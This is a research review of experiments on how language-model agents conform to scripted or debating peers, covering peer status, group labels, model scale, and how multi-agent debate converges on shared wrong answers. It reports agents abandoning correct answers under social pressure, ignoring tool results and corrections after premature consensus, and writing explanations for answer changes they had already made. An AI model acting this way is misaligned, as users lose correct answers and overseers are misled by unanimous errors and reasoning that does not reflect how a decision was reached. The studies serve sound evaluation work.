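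To correct for lucky guesses, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the remaining answers. Lucky guesses therefore explain only part of the effect. The correction may go too far, because it also removes answers that the model knew but gave up to a single peer. For answers that models know, the MMLU rate is probably between 14.7% and 22.8%.

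### When following the group makes sense

An agent can sensibly change its answer when peers disagree, because their answers are evidence. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of answer A on a four-option question and divides the other 10% equally among B, C and D. Suppose also that each peer is right 70% of the time and chooses each wrong option 10% of the time. A peer is then seven times as likely to say B when B is right as when A is right.

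The agent starts out considering A 27 times as likely as B. Each independent peer who says B multiplies the odds in favor of B by 7, so one peer is not enough to change the agent's answer. Four independent peers who say B multiply the odds by 7⁴, or 2,401. B is then about 89 times as likely as A, and the agent should switch. But if the four peers are copies that always give the same answer, they count as only one, and the agent should keep A.

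Hussain and Nielbo's prompt did not tell the models whether the four assistants were independent. Switching to the assistants' answer may have been reasonable given the text in a model's context, even when the experimenters had scripted that answer to be wrong. When all four peers gave the right answer, the models corrected 59.1% of their own wrong MMLU answers. Any attempt to reduce conformity could reduce this benefit.

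Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from tests of four small models with six scripted peers. Compared with a divided group, six wrong peers raised the share of initially right answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 62.9%. Six right peers raised the share of initially wrong answers that models corrected only from 32.7% to 51.5%. However, the divided group favoured the right answer, which three peers gave while the other three each gave a different wrong one. This lowered the 15.6% baseline and raised the 32.7% baseline. The gap between 62.9% and 51.5% is much smaller than the gap between the two increases, and the questions that models first got wrong were probably harder.

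*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) found that peers had little influence on a model when it gave their answer a very low probability, as would be expected if models treat peers' answers as evidence. The study tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model filled each blank 100 times, which showed which words it was most likely to choose. It then chose between two words in multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing up to ten participants choose the word it had used less often to fill the blank.

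With ten participants, the group's choice of a word made models choose it more often, by an average of 49 percentage points if it was already one of their preferred words. The increase was 30 points for words they had never written but that meant nearly the same as their favorite, 24 points for words with a somewhat similar meaning, and zero for words with a very different one. Increasing the group from five to ten made little difference.

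In one fill-in-the-blank sentence, a student facing trigonometry problems on an exam can't shake a feeling of ____. GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when it answered alone. After five participants chose "anxiety", it chose "anxiety" in 96% of trials. Participants who chose "excitement" had no effect, even when there were ten of them.

Replacing "dread" with "anxiety" is not a mistake, so this experiment does not show how often frontier models switch from a correct factual answer to a wrong one. It does suggest that they are most likely to adopt errors that are plausible. In the discount-code job, peers who say the discount applies after tax would probably have more influence than peers who say the shop wants to raise the price. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group could lead a model to an answer far from its original one through a series of small steps, but they did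 not test this.

### An answer with nobody behind it

A scripted peer adds both a speaker and a wrong answer to a prompt. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separates the two by removing the speaker. Six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read six lines of text giving a wrong answer, and answered again. The wrong answer stayed the same in every condition, but the experimenters changed who, if anyone, appeared to be giving it.

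When the lines read only "The answer is B", without a speaker, the models lost 66.5% of their right answers. They lost 57.4% when each line came from a numbered person and 79.4% when the answer came from a panel of expert professors. When asked to double-check without any suggested answer, they lost only 10.3%. Lines that named an option not on the list also had a much smaller effect, with a loss of 15.2%.

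These results suggest that studies of conformity partly measure how models respond to repeated text. In a group of agents, a peer's message replaces a right answer with a wrong one whether the speaker or the text causes the change, but the remedy may differ. Hiding the agents' names and roles would not help much if the bare answer causes most of the change.

Repetition can also make one source look like several. In a smaller test with two of the models, Hu and Qu compared repeated lines that had no speaker to lines from different named speakers. Six repeated lines overturned 74.7% of correct answers, while lines from six speakers overturned 62.7%. An error that one agent copies into several shared notes might therefore influence small models as much as a real majority, though larger models may respond differently.

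### Certainty, reasons and status

In Hussain and Nielbo's study, models conformed less when the four peers said they were "absolutely certain" than when they answered plainly. Conformity fell on all three sets of questions, and in at least 21 of the 23 models on each. Zhu and colleagues, however, had found that their smaller models conformed more when peers sounded confident.

The results may differ partly because the studies used different baselines. Zhu and colleagues compared confident lines such as "Kings, of course" with conversational ones such as "I think it is Kings". Hussain and Nielbo's plain peers mostly made flat statements such as "The answer is A", which already sound sure. A peer may become more convincing when it drops "I think" but less convincing when it adds "absolutely certain".

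Confident agents also tend to prevail in live discussions. *CRAwDAD* (2025) studied debates between two models about cause and effect and found that models changed their answers more often when their opponent was more confident. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) found that confident agents influenced their peers more but were also more competent. Confidence in a live group can therefore be a useful signal, and it may come with better arguments. This was not true of Hussain and Nielbo's scripted peers, which expressed certainty about answers that were always wrong. Confident agents do not always prevail in live debates, however. *CRAwDAD* records 577 cases in which the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with over 90% confidence.

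A model's confidence in its answer does not reliably predict whether it will conform to its peers. Zhu and colleagues found that models were less confident about the answers they later gave up, but the difference can be too small to be useful. In the debates that Hao and colleagues studied, agents that switched after seeing only their peers' answers had started with an average stated confidence of 96.7 out of 100, compared with 97.4 for agents that never changed. Hu and Qu also found that initial confidence barely predicted which answers would change. Once a model had switched, it gave its new wrong answer an average probability of 92%.

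In Hussain and Nielbo's test, peers' answers were slightly more persuasive when they came with a short reason, by 2.1 points on MMLU and 3.2 on SimpleQA, but by only 0.1 on GPQA. The effect appeared in only 12 to 16 of the 23 models, depending on the questions. The reason given was that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which could accompany any answer and is not evidence for it. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a stated reason as evidence, but the test shows little about how models respond to real arguments. In Hao and colleagues' debates, real arguments changed some answers that a bare list of peers' answers had not.

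Peers with high status are more persuasive, as the expert panel in Hu and Qu's experiment showed. When Soffer and colleagues labeled the peers as systems that had passed safety training or a safety audit, conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6%. Labeling them as systems without this credential lowered conformity to 6.2%. A safety audit doesn't measure whether an agent can answer a science question, so the models gave the label more weight than it deserved.

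A peer's status may influence a model more than its stated certainty because a label such as "expert" in the prompt seems to come from someone else, while certainty is only the peer's own claim. This explanation fits the results, but these experiments did not compare the two cues in the same models. The effect of status also depends on the rest of the group. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, giving one peer a title such as "team leader" raised the share of right answers that were lost by five percentage points when the group was divided, but by only two when it was unanimous.

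### Group labels and a single ally

Soffer and colleagues also tested labels that give no information about competence. Twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered questions from nine tasks after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time on average. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed 40.8% of the time, and the other eleven averaged about 10.8%.

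The experimenters then told each model that it belonged to a group and labeled every peer as a member of the same group or another one. The groups were Blue and Green, AI and human, or different model families. On average, conformity rose to 16.7% when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it belonged to the other group. The meaningless color labels reduced conformity the most, to 4.2% when the majority had the other color. The exception was a human majority, which the models followed about as often as an unlabeled one.

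The models' response to an ally was less like that of Asch's participants. One of the seven peers now gave the right answer, which in Asch's experiment had nearly eliminated conformity. Without labels, an ally made no clear difference on average (14.1% compared with 13.3%). With labels, the effect depended on the ally's group:

| Group of the wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
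|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A peer from the majority's group who gave the right answer made little difference. But when the majority belonged to the model's own group, an outsider who gave the right answer made the model more likely to choose the wrong one. One possible reason is that each answer then comes from only one group, so the disagreement appears to be between groups. If several AI agents and one human review something together, the human's objection could therefore strengthen the agents' wrong conclusion.

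Larger models benefited slightly from an unlabeled ally. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less, by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while five smaller models conformed more. The benefit was larger in Hussain and Nielbo's study, where replacing one of four wrong peers with a correct one lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. Their models were mostly larger, and the ally was one of four peers instead of one of seven. Support from peers also seems to help in live debates. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent had started with it.

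Soffer and colleagues had told the models to answer immediately. When they asked the models to reason first, conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The majority's group no longer made a statistically clear difference on average, with conformity at 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from the other. An ally from the model's own group still reduced conformity to a majority from the other group, bringing it down to 3.9%.

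### Agreeing with peers and agreeing with a user

Conformity to peers resembles *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user, but the two may have different causes. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters often prefer answers that agree with them. Soffer and colleagues point out that this training gives a model no similar reason to please a peer. In their experiment, conformity increased most when the majority consisted of other AI systems. If conformity came from a general tendency to please people, human majorities should have been the most persuasive.

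The scripted experiments do not completely separate the two causes. Soffer and colleagues put the peers' answers in the user's message, as did Hussain and Nielbo, so a model could have taken them as a hint about what the user believed. An experimenter could test this by presenting the same wrong answer as the user's own opinion, as a quotation in the user's message, or as text from a tool, and comparing how often the model adopts it in each case.

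## Whether more capable models conform less

"More capable" can mean that a model has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answers more of the questions correctly on its own, or belongs to a newer generation. These often go together, but they predict conformity quite differently.

### More parameters

Soffer and colleagues tested twelve models. Those with up to 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% for those with 7 to 14 billion and 7.1% for those with at least 27 billion. The high rate in the smallest group comes from only two models, one of which is the outlier Llama-3.2-3B. Across all twelve, the rank correlation between size and conformity was −0.47, where −1 would mean that conformity fell with every step up in size. With so few models, a correlation of that strength could be chance (p = 0.13).

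Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between model size and conformity on MMLU (r = 0.01). They measured size by active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, because *mixture-of-experts* models run only part of their network at a time. Active parameters ranged from 2.4 to 70 billion, which they argue is wide enough to reveal an effect. But every model in the study has at least 14 billion total parameters, and most of the decline that Soffer and colleagues measured occurs below that size. Of the thirteen models that use all their parameters at once, eleven have between 24 and 36 billion. The study therefore gives little evidence about how conformity changes when a developer makes the same kind of model ten times larger.

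Comparisons within one model family come closer to answering that. Soffer and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues, who found that a score for independence from peers rose from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 to 57.6% for the 72-billion version. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) simulated a quiz in which each peer either repeated the model's first answer or gave a different one. The share of right answers a model kept rose from 67% to 74% between the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and from 64% to 68% between Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

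Some studies also found more conformity in the larger model. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, showed models what other participants had said before a vote, then asked the models to vote. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 showed no conformity in any condition, while the 70-billion-parameter version followed the others every time when the votes carried names. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave in to a majority in 8% of cases and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 in 39%, although the two models were given different question sets.

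Experimental design can affect conformity more than model size does. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when faced with six unanimous peers in Qu and colleagues' experiment, but conformed at most 16.9% of the time with seven unanimous peers in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different questions and prompts. Qu and colleagues kept the model's first answer in the conversation and asked it to reconsider, whereas Soffer and colleagues started a new conversation. Comparing a small model's rate from one study with a large model's rate from another therefore does not isolate the effect of size.

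### Higher accuracy on the task

Accuracy predicts conformity better than size does. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, models that answered more MMLU questions correctly on their own also gave up fewer of those answers (r = −0.64, r² = 0.41), so accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation in conformity between models. The correlation was −0.49 on GPQA but only −0.17 on SimpleQA, where knowing more facts doesn't help a model check any one of them.

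Accuracy and conformity are much more strongly correlated between subjects than between models. When Hussain and Nielbo averaged the 23 models' results for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, the correlation was −0.92. Averaging over many models strengthens the correlation by removing much of the noise. Lucky guesses probably contribute too, since they make up about a third of a model's right answers in a subject where it scores 50%, compared with 4% where it scores 90%. But guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the MMLU correlation between models barely changed, to −0.62, when Hussain and Nielbo counted only the answers that models had kept when a single peer gave a wrong one.

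Soffer and colleagues found a similar pattern within each model, which conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for the other eleven models. They conclude that larger models conform less because they solve more tasks. Size did correlate strongly with accuracy (0.95), but the link between accuracy and conformity is less certain, because a model's average accuracy did not clearly predict its average conformity when it had to answer immediately (correlation −0.45, p = 0.14). Even the largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-72B, conformed more than 32% of the time on the hard questions in MMLU-Pro, which is above the rate that Asch measured in people.

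### Newer generations

The models Hussain and Nielbo tested include two pairs of similar size from successive generations. The table shows how often these models switched to a wrong answer given by four peers. It also includes an older and a newer model whose results don't fit a simple trend.

| Model | Year | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 77.6% |
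| Qwen3.6-35B | 2026 | 3.4% | 23.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 8.7% | 42.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2026 | 9.2% | 38.9% | 68.3% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 2024 | 1.8% | 10.1% | 63.0% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 2026 | 21.5% | 76.0% | 78.9% |

Qwen improved greatly on all three tests, while Gemma hardly changed on MMLU and got worse on SimpleQA. Only the newer Qwen model is a mixture of experts, so the improvement may not come from newer training alone. Yi-1.5, from 2024, conformed least on both multiple-choice tests.

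That study did not include the largest commercial models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 recent models in small teams and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. In one set of tasks, a scripted teammate repeatedly urged the model to take an unsafe shortcut. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic refused in 93% to 98% of tests, compared with 59% for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

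This is good evidence that current flagships can resist one insistent peer, but general capability may not be the reason. GPT-6 Luna had one of the lowest overall scores in the benchmark and still refused 94% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro (86% versus 69%). Wu and colleagues point out that developers train frontier models specifically for safety, which would explain why a weak model from such a developer refuses about as often as a strong one.

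The same flagships gave way easily in negotiations. They asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs but accepted its weaker offer in 81%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8% on these tasks, while Nemotron 3 Ultra, which ranked near the bottom on most others, had the highest score at 53%. This reversal is partly due to the scoring, which gave a model half credit for holding firm even if it never reached the best agreement. Giving way was often a minor concession rather than a serious error, because the flagships' agreements preserved most of the value available to the two sides.

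### Tasks without an answer to check

Some studies find no link between capability and conformity because their tasks have no right answer. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) ran discussions among 20 agents about policies such as a ban on gas-powered leaf blowers. YS gave 16 of the agents a private objection to the policy and told them to fit in, then counted an agent as conforming if its public statements were neutral or supportive. The conformity rate was 64% for GPT-4o-mini, 79% for the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across eight models, the correlation between capability and conformity was 0.07.

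This is compatible with Hussain and Nielbo's results. Knowledge can help a model defend a correct answer about physics, but it can't settle whether a neighborhood should ban leaf blowers. An agent that hides its objection after being told to fit in is also following its prompt, which a more capable model might do more reliably.

YS therefore repeated the discussions without the instruction to fit in and without a statement that other people seemed to support the policy. Conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%, but the order of the models changed. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92% to 52%, the lowest rate, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 79% to 89%. The three models from 2024 now had the three lowest rates. Newer models may conform more in such discussions, or they may just word their objections more diplomatically. The scoring method can't distinguish the two because it counts neutral statements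 as conformity.

Other tests with room for interpretation also show strong peer influence on large or recent models. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) reports large opinion shifts among models as big as Llama-70b and Qwen-72b. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's fill-in-the-blank test, with ten participants, models shifted toward another of their own preferred words by anywhere from 33 percentage points (Claude Opus 5.5) to 73 (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

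### What reasoning and training change

Reasoning before answering seems to strengthen the tendency of more capable models to conform less. When Soffer and colleagues let models reason, conformity fell from 27.8% to 14.3% among the smallest models and from 7.1% to 2.6% among the largest. The correlation between size and conformity strengthened to −0.78, which is unlikely to be chance even with twelve models. This may be because a larger model can use the extra text to work out the answer, whereas a weaker model may reason its way to a mistake.

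Hussain and Nielbo's results support this explanation. On MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and also made models accept more corrections from peers. On subjects that depend on recall, it made little difference to either. Reasoning also did not improve both on GPQA, where a model could often derive the answer in principle but these models usually got it wrong.

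Training a model to work in groups can make it conform more or less. Song and colleagues fine-tuned models on the right answers to quiz questions, with peers' answers included in the prompt. Resistance fell by about 16 points, while the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose by about 7. The models seem to have partly learned to copy their peers. When peers gave the right answer, Llama-3B corrected 94.5% of its wrong answers, up from 44.1% before the training. But when the peers' answers were plausible and wrong, fine-tuned models could do worse than the originals.

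Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. This brought resistance back to within a point of its original level and kept the improvement in accepting corrections. It also made models more accurate, both alone and with peers. But in several versions of the training, solo accuracy rose more than accuracy with peers, so the models lost a larger share of their solo accuracy when they worked in a group. Solo tests can therefore overstate how much a model has improved as a member of a team.

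Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this applies to commercial models. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) suggest that training on human preferences rewards deference to whatever is in the context, and that this extends to a group's opinions, but their experiments did not test this hypothesis. Soffer and colleagues note that the published guidelines from OpenAI and Anthropic explain which agents' instructions a model should follow, but not how much weight to give another agent's answer. Training could make agents more deferential if it teaches them to cooperate as subagents, or less deferential if it teaches them to verify reports.

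### Whether the problem will fade

There is good reason to expect conformity to do less damage as models improve, even apart from the rates in these experiments, because an agent can lose a right answer to its peers only if the peers are wrong. If five agents make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time, an agent with the right answer faces at least three wrong peers out of four in 8.4% of cases. If each is right 90% of the time, the figure is 0.4%. Real errors cluster on hard questions, which makes the decline less steep. Still, on a fixed set of tasks, better models should face wrong majorities less often as well as resist them better.

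However, the tasks will change as models improve. Suppose a model gives up 5% of the right answers it can check and 55% of those it can't. If it can check half of its answers, it gives up 30% overall. A better model that can check 90% of them gives up only 10%. But if users then give the better model harder work and it can again check only half of its answers, the rate returns to 30%. A study of models that read images, by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), suggests this is a realistic concern. Soffer and colleagues report that larger models in that study conformed less on simple tasks but were as vulnerable as small ones at the limit of their abilities.

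Lower conformity may also be a poor sign of progress if a model simply ignores its peers. Qu and colleagues' four small models differ greatly in this respect, although all have 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Model | Right answers lost to six wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
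| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Gemma rejected nearly every correction, though it looks like the safest model if one reads only the middle column. Qwen went along with almost any unanimous group. Neither was good at telling right peers from wrong ones, which is the ability a group of agents needs.

More accurate models may have a milder form of Gemma's problem. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, receptivity, the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when peers are right, fell as accuracy rose (r = −0.42 on MMLU). This may be partly because a strong model has already answered the easy questions correctly, so its remaining errors include more firmly held mistakes and probably more cases where the answer key is wrong. Song and colleagues found that larger models were usually better at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, so a model doesn't have to get worse at one to improve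 at the other.

Together, these studies support the conclusion that more accurate models give up fewer right answers on questions of fixed difficulty that they can work out for themselves. They do not establish that each new generation conforms less, or that conformity declines on the hardest work a model can do, which is usually the work developers want a group of agents to help with.

Researchers could test whether more capable models conform less by comparing several generations of one model family on questions that are equally hard for each model. For example, they could use open-ended questions that each model answers correctly in about 70% of repeated attempts alone, which would also make lucky guesses rare. Each model would then see peers give correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. It would also answer again without peers but with the same computing budget,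 since models differ widely in how often they change an answer unprompted. Hao and colleagues ran a control without peers, and *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also matches the computing budget, but neither adjusts the difficulty of the questions to compare generations. If newer models kept more of their correct answers and accepted at least as many corrections, conformity would be becoming less of a problem. If they did better only on the old questions, the problem would persist on harder ones.

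## How debate can end in a shared wrong answer

In most experiments on conformity, one model faced scripted peers whose answers never changed. In a debate, every agent reads the others' answers and revises its own, so either a right or a wrong answer can spread through the group.

### The protocol and its first results

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form of debate that most later studies use. Copies of one model first answer alone, then in each following round read each other's full responses and update their answers. They usually converge on one answer, and later studies settle any remaining disagreement by a vote.

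In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent set up the problem wrongly and counted 225 gems, while the other correctly found 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent fixed the number of rubies but made a new mistake and answered 560. One round later, it also answered 595.

Debate was meant to let agents check each other's reasoning, which a vote can't do. Du and colleagues found debates that reached the right answer even though every agent started with a wrong one. With three copies of GPT-3.5, debate solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a vote among three. On school mathematics, the figures were 85%, 77% and 81%. That four-point lead over the vote is about equal to the margin of error, and the debating agents wrote at least twice as many answers as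 the voting ones. Du and colleagues also saw debates converge on wrong answers, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the benefit of having several answers from the benefit of discussing them. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks. The researchers compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after debate, using three debate designs at three lengths each.

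| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting alone improved on a single agent more than any debate did, and it used fewer tokens. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and debate differed by less than two points on each of four benchmarks.

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, the best debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. Part of debate's loss in mathematics may be an artifact of the 512-token limit that Choi and colleagues set for each response. When *Who Convinced Whom?* tried the same limit on a newer Qwen model, 28% to 50% of responses were cut off before reaching a final answer. For Llama, the vote also led on the other five benchmarks, by 66.1% to 64.7%.

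The way a program extracts answers from agents' responses can change whether debate or voting scores higher. Choi and colleagues tested Qwen on school mathematics. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction rules, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of the early gains from debate may therefore have come from the program misreading correct first answers.

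### A model in which debate is neutral

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a mathematical model that works like drawing balls from an urn. Each agent has an urn of balls labeled with possible answers, and it answers by drawing one ball and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for its own answer and one for each answer it read.

Take three agents that all read one another. Each starts with two balls for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, so each is right with probability 2/3. After one round, every urn holds six balls:

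| Agents that answered correctly | Probability | Share of right balls afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 |
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 |

Weighting each share by its probability gives an average of 2/3, the same share the agents started with. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a *martingale*. A single debate can move toward or away from the right answer, but in the model these movements cancel out on average.

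Debate still changes the group's decisions. All three urns have received the same balls, so the agents' next answers are no longer independent. In this example, after one round, the chance that all three agents are wrong rises from 3.7% to 5.7%, and the chance that the majority is right falls from 74.1% to 72.4%. Debate can therefore make unanimous errors more common and the majority vote less accurate, even if each agent's accuracy stays the same.

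The proof requires each agent's chance of being right to equal the average chance among the agents it reads, including itself. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail if three agents form a line and only the middle one reads both others. Suppose each starts with one right and one wrong ball, and only the agent at one end answers correctly. Counting from that end, their shares of right balls become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The average is 38.3%, below the middle agent's 40%, so the middle agent's expected share falls slightly, to 39.4%. It would have risen by the same amount if the agent at that end had been the only one to answer wrongly, so the line doesn't favor the truth.

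A more important assumption is that each answer adds one ball, however good the reasons for it. If a right answer added two balls because its arguments were more convincing, the agents' expected accuracy in the example would rise from 66.7% to 73.6% in one round, whereas accuracy would fall if wrong answers were more convincing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues use this to argue for weighting answers by the agents' confidence in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which helps only if confident agents are right more often. They also show that more varied first answers can help without changing the rule, because the right answer is then more likely to be among them.

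To test how much a bias toward the truth could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to make any agent that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the vote's accuracy. Developers could use this method only if they already knew the answers, and it also preserves lucky guesses.

The agents' measured accuracy stayed roughly constant over five rounds on most benchmarks, as the model predicts, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The measurements also seem to begin after the first exchange. Qwen agents averaged 54% on arithmetic in the first recorded round, although a single Qwen agent scored 81%. If the measurements do start that late, they miss a large drop in accuracy during the first exchange.

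### What happens when agents read each other

*Who Convinced Whom?* examines that exchange more closely, using three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Its 2,400 questions cover knowledge, moral judgment and safety. In the control, called *reflection*, the same agents answered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses.

To find out when agents changed their minds, the researchers took responses that ended in a new answer and went back to the point where the agent had read the messages but not yet written anything. They then forced the model to choose an option immediately. For Qwen, the forced choice matched the eventual new answer in 65.4% of the changes made in debate and 22.3% of those made in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

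Often, then, an agent already favors its new answer before it writes an explanation for the change. The change may still be a good one, since a model may recognize a correct argument as it reads it. But the agent's peers may take the explanation as the result of a fresh check, and peers' explanations had more influence than their answers. For Qwen, the odds of choosing a peer's answer over its own rose by a factor of 1.8 when it saw only the peers' answers and by a factor of 3.7 when it saw only their reasoning.

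After three rounds, debate improved on the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically unclear 0.5 points for Llama. These figures exclude questions with numerical answers and questions where the program could not read an agent's first or last answer. The vote counted only three answers, while each debate produced twelve, so the gain doesn't show that debate beats a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

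Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after reflection in all three models. They rose from 6.6% to 9.8% of questions for Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama, and by 3.6 points for Gemma. The increase means that the groups' errors were harder to notice, not that the groups were wrong more often than the initial vote. After debate, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and all three agents gave the same wrong answer on 9.8%, so about nine in ten of the group's errors came with no dissent. A developer who checks only the questions where agents disagree would miss these unanimous errors.

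The first majority usually decided the outcome. When it was wrong, all agents ended the debate with that wrong answer in 76% of cases for both Qwen and Llama. Under reflection, this happened in 54% of cases for Qwen and 43% for Llama. More rounds mostly preserved the agreement. Between rounds 6 and 11 of a longer run, the agents wrote about eight million tokens, but their answers hardly changed.

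By round 12, three debating agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters on questions where they had initially disagreed, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. The number would also fall if debate led them all to the right answer, so a low value does not by itself show that debate failed. It does mean that the second and third agents' agreement adds almost no evidence.

### Whose messages count

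*Who Convinced Whom?* also tested how a peer's description affects the peer's influence. The prompt presented the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Compared with a poor record, a strong one multiplied the odds of choosing the peer's answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Presenting the peer as a professor rather than an ordinary person multiplied the odds by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

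Giving more weight to a record than to a title is sensible, but the prompt was the models' only evidence for either. A developer who measures each agent's accuracy could use this tendency to make accurate agents more influential, while a false or outdated record would do the opposite.

Agents also favored whatever the prompt presented as their own work. When the researchers swapped the labels on two responses, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's previous opinion, the odds of choosing that text's answer roughly doubled for Qwen and rose more for the other two models. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

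### Early agreement and ignored corrections

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after a group agrees too soon. The researchers collected 3,211 failed debates on subjects including medicine, finance and programming, and had language models label the errors in each one. The models' labels closely matched those that people gave to a sample of the debates.

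After *premature consensus*, agents ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of debates, 2.8 times as often as in debates that had reached the same round without premature consensus. They ignored a correction in 16.5%, 1.6 times as often as in the same comparison group. In the discount-code job, agents that had already agreed that amounts were in dollars might disregard a database query that returns 4000 for a $40 order, which shows that the amount is in cents.

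Errors can also come before early agreement. Premature consensus followed an ignored tool result in 70.7% of debates, 1.4 times the usual rate. Pitre and colleagues therefore don't claim that early agreement causes the later errors. A hard or misleading question could cause both.

They also labeled 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successful ones and 71% of the failed ones. The label may exaggerate this difference, since quick agreement looks less premature when the answer is right.

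These debates corrected more wrong majorities than they created, although Pitre and colleagues emphasize the failures. Over six datasets, the first majority was right in 38.7% of runs and the final one in 55.8%. About a third of wrong majorities became right, while 9% of right majorities became wrong. On ethics questions, however, the share of right majorities fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. The study had no control in which agents reflected alone, so the overall improvement might come from extra thinking or from tools rather than from peers.

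Agents that were right but in the minority usually failed to change the group's answer, succeeding in 5.8% of runs and failing in 13.5%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and it made groups suppress correct minority answers more often.

### When agents change their answers

Other debates hardly change the agents' positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, discuss 50 political and social questions with no right answer. The agents' final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

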